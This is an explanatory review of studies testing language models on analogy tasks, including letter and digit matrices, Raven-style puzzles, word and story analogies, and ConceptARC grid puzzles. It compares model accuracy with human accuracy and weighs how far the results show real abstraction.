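The models made one kind of error that neither children nor adults made. When a b became a c, the models sometimes changed g h to g c, copying the letter instead of the relation. Such literal answers made up between 5 and 21 percent of the models' replies. Other people have given literal answers to longer strings, as Lewis and Mitchell's sample shows, but people seem not to do so on very short and simple problems.

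### Moving the blank in a digit matrix

Solving a digit matrix doesn't depend on the order of the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell made two altered versions of Webb and colleagues' matrices. In one, the blank could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the bottom right. In the other, symbols replaced the digits. They gave each of 301 people ten matrices, all from the same version.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
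|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 scored nearly ten points higher than people on the original number matrices, but almost thirty points lower when the blank was in a different position. It did worse on the altered matrices whether they had one rule or several. Two later versions of GPT-4 did no better. People scored slightly higher on the altered matrices than on the originals, but perhaps only because different groups solved the two versions.

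Here is an easy matrix of the altered kind:

```
2  3  4
3  _  5
4  5  6
```

The answer is 4. The digits are in their usual order, and the solver doesn't have to count any further than in the original version, so Webb and colleagues' explanation for the letter strings doesn't account for this result. GPT-4 could also locate the gap, giving the correct position all nine times Lewis and Mitchell asked for it. GPT-3.5 was right six times out of nine, so it may have been somewhat confused about the layout.

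Replacing the digits with symbols lowered the models' accuracy by about two points. If they had solved the original matrices by recalling common runs of digits, their accuracy should have fallen sharply, so this is fair evidence that they were using relations among the cells. But Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out the progressions, because symbols have no order. The remaining rules, such as "the same item all along the row" or "the same three items in every row", depend only on which items are the same and which are different.

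This helps explain the letter-string results. Models coped with new symbols when the rule was about sameness, as in these matrices or in Stevenson and colleagues' repetition problems. They mostly failed when the rule was about order in a sequence they had just been shown, although GPT-3 succeeded at sorting strings in the shuffled alphabet. The models could abstract from surface form for some relations but not for others.

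When the blank is moved, the order of the text may instead be an auxiliary demand. A system trained to predict the next piece of text is well suited to filling a blank in the last cell, but a blank in the middle requires an answer that belongs earlier in the text. People don't have this problem because they see the whole grid at once. A defender could say that reading order has nothing to do with the rules of the puzzle, and that a fair test would exclude it.

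Some evidence supports this. GPT-4 gave the right contents for 47.7 percent of the moved blanks, which guessing would rarely achieve, so it could evidently find many of the rules and use them out of sequence. Musker and colleagues also found that the order of the rows affected models but not people, which suggests that layout itself hurts these systems' performance.

This doesn't fully excuse the model, because it answers after reading the whole grid and only has to use the cells on both sides of a gap. Someone who can complete "2 3 _" but not "2 _ 4" knows how to continue a row, but probably doesn't understand the rule that the digits rise by one, since that rule determines the middle digit as well as the last. Counting can reasonably be treated as separate from analogy, but being able to use a relation from either end is much closer to what it means to grasp that relation.

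A tester could let the model copy out the grid in a different order before it answers. For a matrix whose rule runs only along the rows, putting the unfinished row last would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from reading order and how much from having to fill a gap. Lewis and Mitchell didn't try this; they deliberately kept to simple prompts and direct answers, which Webb and colleagues had also thought the most interesting case.

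### Longer rows and uncertain values

One of the GPT models' handicaps was having to answer at once, which reasoning models don't have to do. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's open model R1, in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025). The puzzles came from I-RAVEN, a set of computer-generated Raven's matrices, and from I-RAVEN-X, a harder version. Both describe each picture in numbers, so the models didn't have to interpret images.

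In I-RAVEN, each row has three panels, and an attribute such as colour takes one of ten values. In I-RAVEN-X, a row has ten panels, and an attribute can take one of a thousand values. The researchers then added irrelevant attributes with random values to the descriptions, as if the solver had noted the background of each picture as well as the shapes. They also made the relevant values uncertain. Instead of giving a colour as 512, for instance, the description might give 511, 512 and 513 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The true value always had a probability above one half.

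| Version of the puzzle | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN: three panels per row, ten values | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| I-RAVEN-X: ten panels per row, a thousand values | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| I-RAVEN-X with ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| I-RAVEN-X with blurred values | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| I-RAVEN-X with both | 17.0% | 23.2% |

The models picked each answer from a list, so random guessing would score 12.5 percent. Camposampiero and colleagues used a list to steer the models away from unintended rules. In early trials, the models sometimes found genuine patterns that Raven's puzzles don't use, such as relations between the numbers written in binary.

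R1's fall from 80.6 to 23.2 percent is the most striking result in the study, but the second row of the table is more informative about analogy. Its puzzles have longer rows and a wider range of values, which make the problem larger without changing the kinds of rule, and R1's overall score did not fall. Older models seem to handle the same change less well. Some of the rules are arithmetic, so that one panel's value is a sum or difference of others. GPT-4's accuracy on the attributes that follow such rules fell from 73.6 to 8.4 percent between the two sets, even with 21 prompts for each puzzle, while R1's fell from 74.8 to 65.8 percent with one. GPT-4 still scored 76.6 percent overall on the harder set, so a high overall score can hide failure on a whole class of relations.

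The drop in the last row is much larger than the sum of the drops from each change alone. Irrelevant attributes alone lowered R1's score by 6 points, and blurred values alone lowered it by 20. If the two effects had simply added up, R1 would have scored about 57 percent with both, and o3-mini about 64. In *I-RAVEN-X* (2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues mention two possible causes. The prompts may have become too complicated for the models to pick out patterns in them, or the models may be unable to reason about several uncertain quantities at once. The experiments don't distinguish between these causes. With its reasoning effort set to high, o3-mini scored only 31 percent and used an average of more than 53,000 tokens per puzzle.

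The puzzles were still solvable despite the noise, since ARLC scored 88 percent in its best run on the same combination. ARLC is a program built for Raven's matrices that combines a neural network's style of learning with explicit rules. Unlike a general model, it can't do anything else.

These results are still weak evidence of missing abstraction, for two reasons. Blurring the values means the models must also reason with probabilities, so the hardest puzzles are not strictly variants of the original problems. Camposampiero and colleagues also didn't test people. Most people would presumably struggle with thirty-odd descriptions full of probabilities and irrelevant numbers, and without human scores we can't tell whether the models' scores dropped more than people's would.

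R1's good result on the longer rows doesn't settle the argument about alphabets either. Its puzzles used ordinary numbers in their ordinary order, while the GPT models failed worst with orders they had only just been shown. A limited search found no retest of the shuffled alphabets or the moved blanks on the leading models of 2026. Newer models that reason at length and run code could do much better than GPT-4 did when it had to answer at once. But if they turn the letters into numbers first, Lewis and Mitchell's objection to GPT-4's scores will apply to theirs too. A more telling test would allow written steps, forbid code, and use the steps to check whether the model had looked up the next letter or counted to it.

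## Word and story analogies

Language models have had far more practice with words and stories than with shuffled alphabets, and trouble with counting can't explain their failures here. But the right answer to a word or story analogy often resembles the question, so a model can find it by association without using the relation. In tests that separated association from the relation, GPT-4 and other models of its time often chose a story that looked similar over one with the same relation. Some later models give many right answers that association can't explain, though wrong answers with strong associations still mislead most of them.

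### Word vectors and the parallelogram

In 1973, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space and that a relation is the step from one point to another. To solve "A is to B as C is to …", the solver takes the step from A to B and repeats it from C:

D = B − A + C

The four points form a parallelogram. Some forty years later, programs such as word2vec and GloVe made the idea easy to try. They learn a vector, or list of numbers, for each word from the other words that occur near it in text. A GloVe vector may have 300 numbers, but invented vectors with two numbers are enough to show the method:

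```
man     (2, 1)        king    (8, 1)
woman   (2, 4)        queen   (8, 4)

woman − man + king  =  (2 − 2 + 8,  4 − 1 + 1)  =  (8, 4)
```

Ideally, the result is the vector for "queen". With real vectors, the result rarely matches a word's vector exactly, so the method returns the word whose vector is nearest.

*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reviews two early criticisms. Linzen made one of them in 2016, pointing out that the word nearest the result is often one of the words in the question. If "woman" were at (2, 2), the result would be (8, 2), which is 1 unit from "king" and 2 units from "queen", so the method would answer "king". Researchers got "queen" only because they excluded the question's own words.

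Rogers, Drozd and Li added in 2017 that the usual answers tend to follow from how similar the words are, whatever the relation. In the invented example, a solver that ignores "man" and "woman" can still answer "queen", because it is the nearest word to "king". To tell the methods apart, a tester needs another word, such as "prince" at (7, 1). "Prince" is closer to "king" than "queen" is, so a solver that relies on association answers "prince". With "woman" back at (2, 4), the parallelogram method still gives "queen".

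### Completions by people and models

In 2020, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths compared these methods on word analogies that people had completed. The parallelogram predicted people's most common answers fairly well, but similarity to C predicted the full range of answers better. They concluded that the parallelogram may be a poor account of how people produce analogies.

Liu, Griffiths and colleagues suspected that people might be bad at producing analogies they would recognise as good. They had six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, complete the same 846 analogies 40 times each. Then 390 people rated about 4,000 of the completed analogies from 1 to 7 on how well the second pair kept the relation of the first.

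Raters scored five of the six models significantly higher than people, but the largest average difference was only 0.18 points. The models sometimes gave a better answer than any person did. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to …", the model answer "shock" scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. But most of the gap came from uncommon, weak human answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse. The four open models also ran with a setting that discards the least likely words, which made them less likely to give a strange answer.

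The support for the parallelogram comes from the ratings. When a model's answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's answers to the same problem, raters tended to prefer the model's. Greater similarity to C counted slightly against an answer. Raters also preferred rarer words, but this didn't account for the parallelogram's effect.

The parallelogram did less well at predicting which answers people and models gave. Similarity to C was still the better predictor overall for both. Liu and colleagues suggest that good answers usually fit the parallelogram and are also similar to C, as "queen" is. Even after they adjusted the GloVe vectors to fit parallelograms more closely, the correlation between fit and ratings was only 0.24, so fit accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in ratings. They also found little sign of parallelograms in the models' internal vectors, so a model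 may give answers that fit the rule without computing them that way.

GloVe learns only from which words occur near each other, so a parallelogram among its vectors is itself a statistical pattern in how words are used. The result therefore doesn't show that relations are separate from statistics. This fits Piantadosi and Hill's view that text carries a lot of information about how concepts are related.

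### Answering without the first pair

Young children often solve analogies by association. A four-year-old asked to complete "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to …" may say "egg", where an adult would say "chicken coop". In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight models do the same. They used 855 Dutch problems from an online learning game that 14,006 children aged seven to twelve had played. Each problem has five answer options, all associated with the third word.

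The most useful test left out the first pair and gave the model only "chicken is to …" and the options. A model that still chooses correctly can't be using the relation between horse and stable. Johnson and colleagues then set aside the problems each model had solved this way and measured its accuracy on the rest, with the first pair restored.

| | Full analogy | Third word only | Full analogy, on problems missed with the third word only |
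|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% |

Random guessing would score 20 percent. The three strongest models did about as well on the full analogies as a sample of 120 adults.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association. The middle column doesn't establish this, because adults also got about 57 percent right from the third word alone, and we wouldn't infer that they ignore the first pair when they have it. The column measures how many problems association could solve. The last column is better evidence of what the models do. Claude missed 343 problems without the first pair and solved about 274 of them with it. Those solutions make up more than a third of its right answers and are hard to explain unless the model used the pair. The same 343 problems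 were very hard for children who rely on association. Seven-year-olds got 15 percent right, which is below chance, and twelve-year-olds got 44 percent.

Like the children, most of the models still did worse when a wrong option was closely associated with the third word, and when the two pairs came from distant subjects. Claude was the only model for which neither effect was significant across the full set. But when the models made mistakes, they rarely chose the same wrong option as the children. The mistakes of GPT-4o and Gemini were somewhat closer to those of adults, although only about four adults had tried each problem.

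### When every option is a possible match

Das and Balke (2025), in *From Prototypical to Relational*, wanted a harder test, because GPT-4o already did much better than people on 374 word analogies from old SAT exams. They wrote 1,210 problems in which every option shares at least one relation with the question. One asks which pair best matches Washington and the United States:

- Seoul and South Korea
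- Moroni and Comoros
- Kingstown and Saint Vincent
- Ottawa and Canada

All four are a capital and its country, so the best answer depends on what else counts. Das and Balke scored each option in three ways. The first, relational overlap, takes every relation that the two pairs share, multiplies its importance in one pair by its importance in the other, and adds up the products. If two pairs share "capital of", with an importance of 3 in each, and "seat of government", with an importance of 2 in each, the total is 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13. An option that shares only "capital of" gets 9. The second compares Wikipedia sentences that mention each pair. The third, prototypicality, uses word vectors to estimate how typical each option is of the relation. London and England are a more typical capital and country than Ngerulmud and Palau.

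The models' choices matched relational overlap least often. GPT-4.1 chose the option with the greatest overlap 30 percent of the time, barely more than the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the most typical option 42 percent of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 24 and 53 percent. Telling the models how to compare the relations usually helped a little, but no model chose the option with the greatest overlap more than about 36 percent of the time. Das and Balke conclude that models rely on familiar associations and fail to compare relations in depth.

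Das and Balke's own example makes that conclusion doubtful. GPT-4.1 chose Ottawa, but the right answer by relational overlap is Seoul. A person could still defend Ottawa because, like Washington and unlike Seoul, it is not the largest city in its country. The answer key depends on which relations GPT-4.1 listed and how it ranked them. Das and Balke checked its rankings against experts' and found good agreement, but only for 12 pairs of countries and capitals. They also compared only models on these problems, so it is not known whether people would choose by overlap.

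Whichever option a model picks, it keeps the main relation. The benchmark therefore measures how models choose among answers that share that relation, and they seem to prefer familiar ones. This preference matters to anyone who wants the closest match, but it is a smaller fault than choosing "egg".

### Order and wording in eighteen stories

Lewis and Mitchell included story analogies in their study of shuffled alphabets and moved blanks, but left out word analogies. They reasoned that language models can solve those easily, probably because of their word vectors. Webb and colleagues' story test had 18 problems from Gentner's research, each with two options, only one of which keeps the original story's causes. In the 2023 data, Lewis and Mitchell noticed that GPT-4 had solved 16 of the 18 when the correct story came first and only 11 when it came second. They repeated the test with GPT-4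 and with 245 people, who did six problems each.

| | Correct story first | Correct story second | Both orders | Correct story paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 31 of 36 (86%) | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| People | 78% | 78% | 78% | 70% |

Order has nothing to do with whether two stories match, so GPT-4's answers depended partly on something irrelevant. But the test used only 18 stories, and the evidence is five problems that GPT-4 solved in one order and missed in the other. If order made no difference, each of the five would be equally likely to be solved in either order, and all five would be solved in the same order about one time in sixteen (2 × ½⁵ = 0.06). This narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard for significance. The 2023 data show a difference in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they come from the same stories.

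A solver can also show an order effect and still have a good deal of ability. One that matched 13 of the 18 stories correctly and always picked the first option for the other five would get exactly GPT-4's scores. GPT-4's average score over both orders was higher than people's.

Lewis and Mitchell paraphrased the correct stories because they suspected that a solver could identify them by comparing sentences and ignoring causes. In the problem about Julius the mule, the correct story follows Julius's story almost sentence by sentence. Julius thinks that the pears seem rotten, and Cindy, in the correct story, thinks that the records look bad. The wrong story lacks this parallel. The paraphrase tells Cindy's story in three sentences that no longer correspond to the sentences in Julius's story.

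GPT-4's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points and people's by 8. If GPT-4's had also fallen by 8 points, it would have got about 28 of 36 right instead of 26, so the claim that it is more sensitive to wording than people are rests on a difference of about two answers. Lewis and Mitchell say they can't tell whether the difference is significant. The drop in people's accuracy is more reliable, because they gave 720 answers to each version, and it suggests that the parallel sentences had helped people too.

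*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) supports the suspicion about a shortcut. The researchers turned each of the original stories into a BERT vector and picked the option whose vector was more similar to the source story's. This simple method was right on 78 percent of the problems, the same share as Lewis and Mitchell's participants. A high score on these 18 problems is therefore weak evidence that a solver has followed the causes in the stories.

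Inani and colleagues also gave the problems to newer models, 100 times each, with the correct story first in half of the runs. Llama 3.1 70B scored 85 percent and GPT-4o 82 percent, compared with 85 percent for the UCLA students in the 2023 study. When the models first wrote themselves a hint about what to compare, their scores rose to 92 and 89 percent. The repeated runs show how consistent each model is, but they don't add to the number of stories.

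One problem that gave the models trouble is about Percy, a mockingbird who sings all summer. When it turns cold, he sings for a squirrel in the hope of getting some seeds, but she refuses because he sings badly. In the correct match, a traveller gives his mother a present in the hope of getting a loan, but she refuses because the present is junk. In the wrong match, the mother refuses because he wasted his time while she worked. Her reason is the moral of Aesop's fable of the grasshopper and the ant, and Percy's summer of singing also resembles that fable. A model trained on many versions of it could easily choose the wrong story, though this explanation is untested.

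### A thousand stories with proverbs

The ARN benchmark largely avoids the problem of sample size, with 1,096 items. Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023), in *ARN*, started from short stories that other researchers had collected to illustrate proverbs. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. Each item has a source story, one analogous story and one that isn't analogous, and Sourati and colleagues controlled how much each option resembles the source in its characters, relationships, actions, goals and places. This gives four kinds of item:

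| Analogous story | Other story | GPT-4 | Sentence similarity alone | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar on the surface | Dissimilar | 94% | 84% | 99% |
| Similar on the surface | Similar | 93% | 72% | 97% |
| Dissimilar | Dissimilar | 57% | 13% | 97% |
| Dissimilar | Similar on the surface | 29% | 1% | 91% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. In the last row, the wrong story is the one that looks similar on the surface, and GPT-4 scored far below chance, so it must often have chosen that story. People's scores fell by only a few points. This is the clearest evidence in the section that a leading model of its time gave more weight to surface resemblance than to relations.

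The test has several limitations. The human scores come from two research assistants, who did only 30 items of each kind. The sentence-similarity program did badly in the last two rows largely because Sourati and colleagues used it to choose the least similar analogous stories. GPT-4's 29 percent shows that it was using more than this kind of similarity, but not enough to avoid being misled by it. Sharing a proverb is also a looser connection than sharing a system of causes, since two stories may both illustrate "no pain, no gain" even if few of their events correspond.

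The best score in the last row is also hard to interpret. UnifiedQA-11B, a much smaller model trained to answer questions, got 75 percent there but only about 60 percent on the easy items in the first two rows. Sourati and colleagues note that a solver could do well in the last row just by choosing the less similar story. That preference would produce UnifiedQA's unusual pattern without any understanding of the proverbs.

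Other early results were similar. Donvito and Lieto describe StoryAnalogy, a collection of 24,000 story pairs, on which ChatGPT chose the most creative analogy from four options at most 44 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for people. Solved examples didn't help ChatGPT, and with three, its accuracy fell to 33 percent.

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) ran the newest retest on the ARN stories in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, and also examined the models' internal states. They report that choosing between one match and one distractor was trivially easy in early trials, so they made the task harder. Each model read a source story and 20 candidates, some of which shared the source's proverb, and scored every candidate from 0 to 10. In one matching pair, one story is about a business owner who remembers early struggles without regret, and the other is about a young presenter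 who grows stronger with each setback.

McGovern and colleagues scored the rankings by mean average precision. For each true match, they calculated the share of stories ranked at or above it that were true matches, and then averaged these shares. If three true matches came first, second and fifth, the score would be (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.87. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from late 2025, both scored 0.82. Two small Llama 3 models scored 0.35. The Llama models ranked a true match above a non-match slightly less than half the time, which is no better than guessing.

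On the same comparison, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked the true match higher 89 percent of the time. This figure combines similar and dissimilar stories, so the newer models might still do poorly where GPT-4 did worst. But if the four kinds of comparison were equally common, accuracy on the hardest kind would be about 56 percent even if every mistake fell there, nearly twice GPT-4's 29 percent. Some of the improvement may come from training data that included the stories and their proverbs, which had been public for years by then.

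## Grid puzzles and the rules behind correct answers

Testers learn little about a model's reasons when it picks one of two stories. They learn more from grid puzzles, because the solver has to build the whole answer and they can also ask for the rule behind it. In the main study of this kind, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did when given the grids as digits, but about a quarter of its right answers came with a rule that missed the intended concept. Given the same puzzles as pictures, it often stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. A right answer is therefore decent evidence that a model found the concept, but probably weaker evidence than the same answer from a person.

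### Chollet's puzzles and ConceptARC

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a collection of 1,000 grid puzzles. Each puzzle includes pairs of "before" and "after" grids, called demonstrations. The grids use up to ten colours and measure at most 30 by 30 cells. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet released 800 of the puzzles and held back the other 200 for testing.

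Chollet thinks most benchmarks mainly test knowledge, and a model trained on vast amounts of text has plenty of it. His puzzles are meant to require only what he calls core knowledge: that the world contains objects, that objects can be counted, and how they can be positioned relative to one another. He tried to keep this knowledge close to what people are born with, so the test would compare people and machines fairly. The rule also changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising the answer to one shouldn't help with the next.

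The demonstrations always fit more than one rule, so ARC also relies on a shared preference about which rule to choose. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents this preference as an assumption that a simple combination of core ideas is a better description than a complicated one.

In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) worried that ARC puzzles, which often combine several concepts, might be too hard to be useful for research. They wrote easier puzzles about 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks. A trick might solve one puzzle about "above and below", but someone who grasps the concept should solve most of its thirty tasks.

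### Four answers to one puzzle

Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave the 480 tasks to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, a digit from 0 to 9 gave each cell's colour. The models had to return the finished grid and a rule in plain words. The human answers came from the 2023 ConceptARC study, in which people recruited online saw coloured grids, drew their answers and wrote down their rules.

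The researchers then sorted the rules into intended ones, unintended ones that still fitted all the demonstrations, and incorrect ones that didn't.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. The grids below are an invented version, small enough to print, in which 0 is the background:

```
Demonstration 1    Demonstration 2    Test
1 1 0              5 5 0              4 4 4
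0 0 0              0 0 0              0 0 0
3 3 0              4 4 4              6 0 0
0 0 0              0 0 0              0 0 0
0 2 2              0 0 6              0 2 2
```

In both demonstrations, only the middle object remains (the 3s in one and the 4s in the other). The table shows how the rules that people and models gave for the real puzzle apply to these grids.

| Solver | Rule in brief | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Test |
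|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top and bottom objects | Right | Right | Right |
| Claude | Remove the top and bottom coloured regions | Right | Right | Right |
| Gemini | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Right | Right | Wrong |
| o3 | Remove every object of the smallest size | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Gemini's rule fits demonstration 1 only because the colours happen to have the numbers 1, 3 and 2. All three objects are the same size, so the rule removes the two with the lowest numbers, which are at the top and bottom. In demonstration 2, it removes the top and bottom objects because they are the smallest. In the test grid, it removes the 6 and the 2s and leaves the row of 4s, but the correct answer keeps the 6. On the real puzzle, Gemini's rule also fit the demonstrations but gave a wrong grid. The numbers were only labels for colours,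 so a person looking at the coloured grids couldn't have used their order.

An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule found the values that occur least often, sorted them by number and returned the second smallest. This happened to give the right colour, so a count of right answers can't distinguish Claude from someone who saw that the answer was the middle colour.

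### Right grids and the rules that came with them

With the text grids, o3 answered 77.1 percent of tasks correctly, compared with 73 percent for people. The main comparison of rules comes from another run, in which the models could write and run Python code. The table shows the kinds of rule that accompanied correct answers in that run.

| | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
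|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27 percent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's right answers. In the run without Python, where o3 scored 77.1 percent, the share was about 32 percent.

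The human figure is less certain than it looks, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19 percent of people's rules, which were unclear or didn't answer the question. Excluding these raises the share of unintended and incorrect rules to 9 percent. If all of them had missed the concept, the share would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since an online worker can understand the concept and still give a vague or careless answer, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. The 2023 study also didn't collect rules for people's wrong answers.

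People and models were also given the puzzles in different formats. It is easy to find rules about numbers when the grid is made of digits, and Beger and colleagues accept that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits. Nobody has tested this. If they did, the difference would have more to do with the format than with the solver. Even then, a high score on digit grids would not prove that a model has humanlike concepts, which is the inference Beger and colleagues set out to challenge.

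A model could find the grid in some other way and then make up a rule to match, so its stated rule may not describe how it reached its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from its stated rule. On the text version, it did in 98 percent of o3's answers and more than 92 percent of the other models' answers. This shows that the rules were relevant to the answers, but a rule made up afterward to fit the grid would pass the same check.

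The models didn't always give the same kind of rule for the same puzzle. When Beger and colleagues repeated 48 tasks three times, each model's rule stayed in the same category all three times for only about 55 percent of the tasks. The overall shares were stable, so they fairly describe how these models tended to answer, but they don't reliably predict what a model will do with any particular puzzle. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

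### The reverse result on pictures

The models did far worse when they were given the puzzles as images. Without Python, o3 got only 5.6 percent of the grids right. Python raised this to 29.2 percent, probably because o3 could use image-processing programs to read the colours. Yet all three models gave the intended rule more often than the right grid.

| | Stated the intended rule | Produced the right grid |
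|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |

The gap between correct rules and correct grids understates how often a model found the intended rule but produced a wrong grid, because some correct grids came with other rules. This happened with o3 on about 20 percent of all tasks, a figure calculated from the detailed results. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in about half of o3's classifiable answers and 77 percent of Gemini's. Accuracy understated the models' grasp of the rules on the pictures and often overstated it on the text grids.

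The models also had trouble writing out their answers. Claude's score on the text grids without Python rises from 60.2 to 72.5 percent if correct grids in the wrong format count as right. Puzzles about counting often have a short row as the answer, and o3 got 80 percent of these right, while people got 61 percent. In the "clean up" puzzles, where the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce the rest of the grid, o3 scored 47 percent and people scored 89 percent. The difficulty of copying a large grid probably explains part of o3's low score, but the models were also missing the concept, since about half of their clean-up rules that fit the demonstrations were unintended.

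### Whether an unintended rule is still abstraction

A defender of the models could say that a rule that works is an abstraction, even if the puzzle's designers didn't intend it. Beger and colleagues don't call unintended rules incorrect, and Hofstadter's letter puzzles also had several defensible answers. One of Gemini's rules supports this defence well. In a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini changed a magenta cell to black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. This is close to a mathematician's definition of "outside" as the region from which one can escape without crossing the boundary. The rule would fail on a thick magenta shape, whose middle cells touch no black, but it is clearly about containment, so counting it as a miss seems harsh.

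Other unintended rules have a weaker connection to the concept. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the one below, and it would have worked on all the test grids for that puzzle. But if a thin diagonal line lay across a solid square, Claude's rule would wrongly pick the line as the bottom shape.

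If unintended rules are genuine abstractions, they should carry over to a new grid about as well as intended ones do. We can test this with the percentages that Beger and colleagues published. Both kinds of rule fitted the demonstrations, and the table shows how often each led to the right test grid in the text version with Python.

| | Intended rules | Led to the right grid | Unintended rules | Led to the right grid |
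|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 275 | 96% | 137 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 221 | 95% | 105 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 276 | 77% | 70 | 36% |

When o3 and Gemini used an unintended rule, it gave the correct answer on the new grid only slightly more than half the time. Harder puzzles may lead to both stranger rules and more mistakes in applying rules, which would exaggerate the difference. Such mistakes can't explain much of the difference for o3, though, because its grids almost always followed from its rules. The defence holds for some unintended rules, such as the one about containment. But nearly half of o3's unintended rules behaved like shortcuts, fitting the examples and failing on the new grid.

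Beger and colleagues also ran a small test of whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the digits. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Averaged over two runs, accuracy fell from 79 to 65 percent on the original ARC puzzles and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor.

They conclude that GPT-5.2 had adapted too closely to the usual digits, which were probably in its training data, and that its scores overstate its ability on unfamiliar puzzles. The test covered one model and one set of symbols, with no human comparison. GPT-5.2 may also just read strings of punctuation less reliably than digits. But it kept more than four fifths of its score on the original puzzles, so most of its success on them didn't depend on the digits.

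### More test grids and less obvious concepts

A model can solve a single test grid by luck. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the only plausible answers were a cyan line along the top or down the right side, so a model with the wrong rule would be right about half the time. With ten such grids, it would get them all right by luck only once in 1,024 attempts.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle generator and used it to make 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each ConceptARC concept, with ten test grids per task. The new tasks are less likely to have appeared in the models' training data than the original ones, which have been public since 2023. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. Every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 percent of the tasks.

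If models always solved either every grid in a task or none, a score of 63 percent would mean solving all ten grids in 63 percent of the tasks. The actual figure was much lower, so models often solved some grids in a task and missed others. Some of their rules may have covered only part of the cases, but mistakes in applying a correct rule also lower the figure. A solver that had the right rule and applied it correctly 95 percent of the time would get all ten grids right in only 60 percent of tasks (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). The result shows that solving one grid doesn't reliably predict solving the next, but not how much of the problem is due to faulty rules.

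The concepts in these puzzles are visible in the grid. To test more distant analogies, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) wrote 200 puzzles for *ARCANA* in which the grid represents something in the world. In one, teal cells are ice, red cells are hot water and blue cells are cold water. Ice melts when it touches hot water, and both become cold water with the same total volume, so three teal cells and four red cells become seven blue cells. In a related puzzle, ice melts only where sunlight reaches it. A solver that had learned only that ice melts would get both puzzles wrong.

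Chen and colleagues gave each puzzle to at least six undergraduates and tested a range of language models. They report that people solved the puzzles reliably and that the models did clearly worse. Models did better on some kinds of puzzle, such as those about animals, when they got a picture as well as the digits, which makes sense because the outline of a cat is hard to see in rows of numbers. A procedure that has the model try out related concepts and then reflect on its attempts solved several puzzles that direct prompting had not, so some of the failures were not fixed limits of the models.

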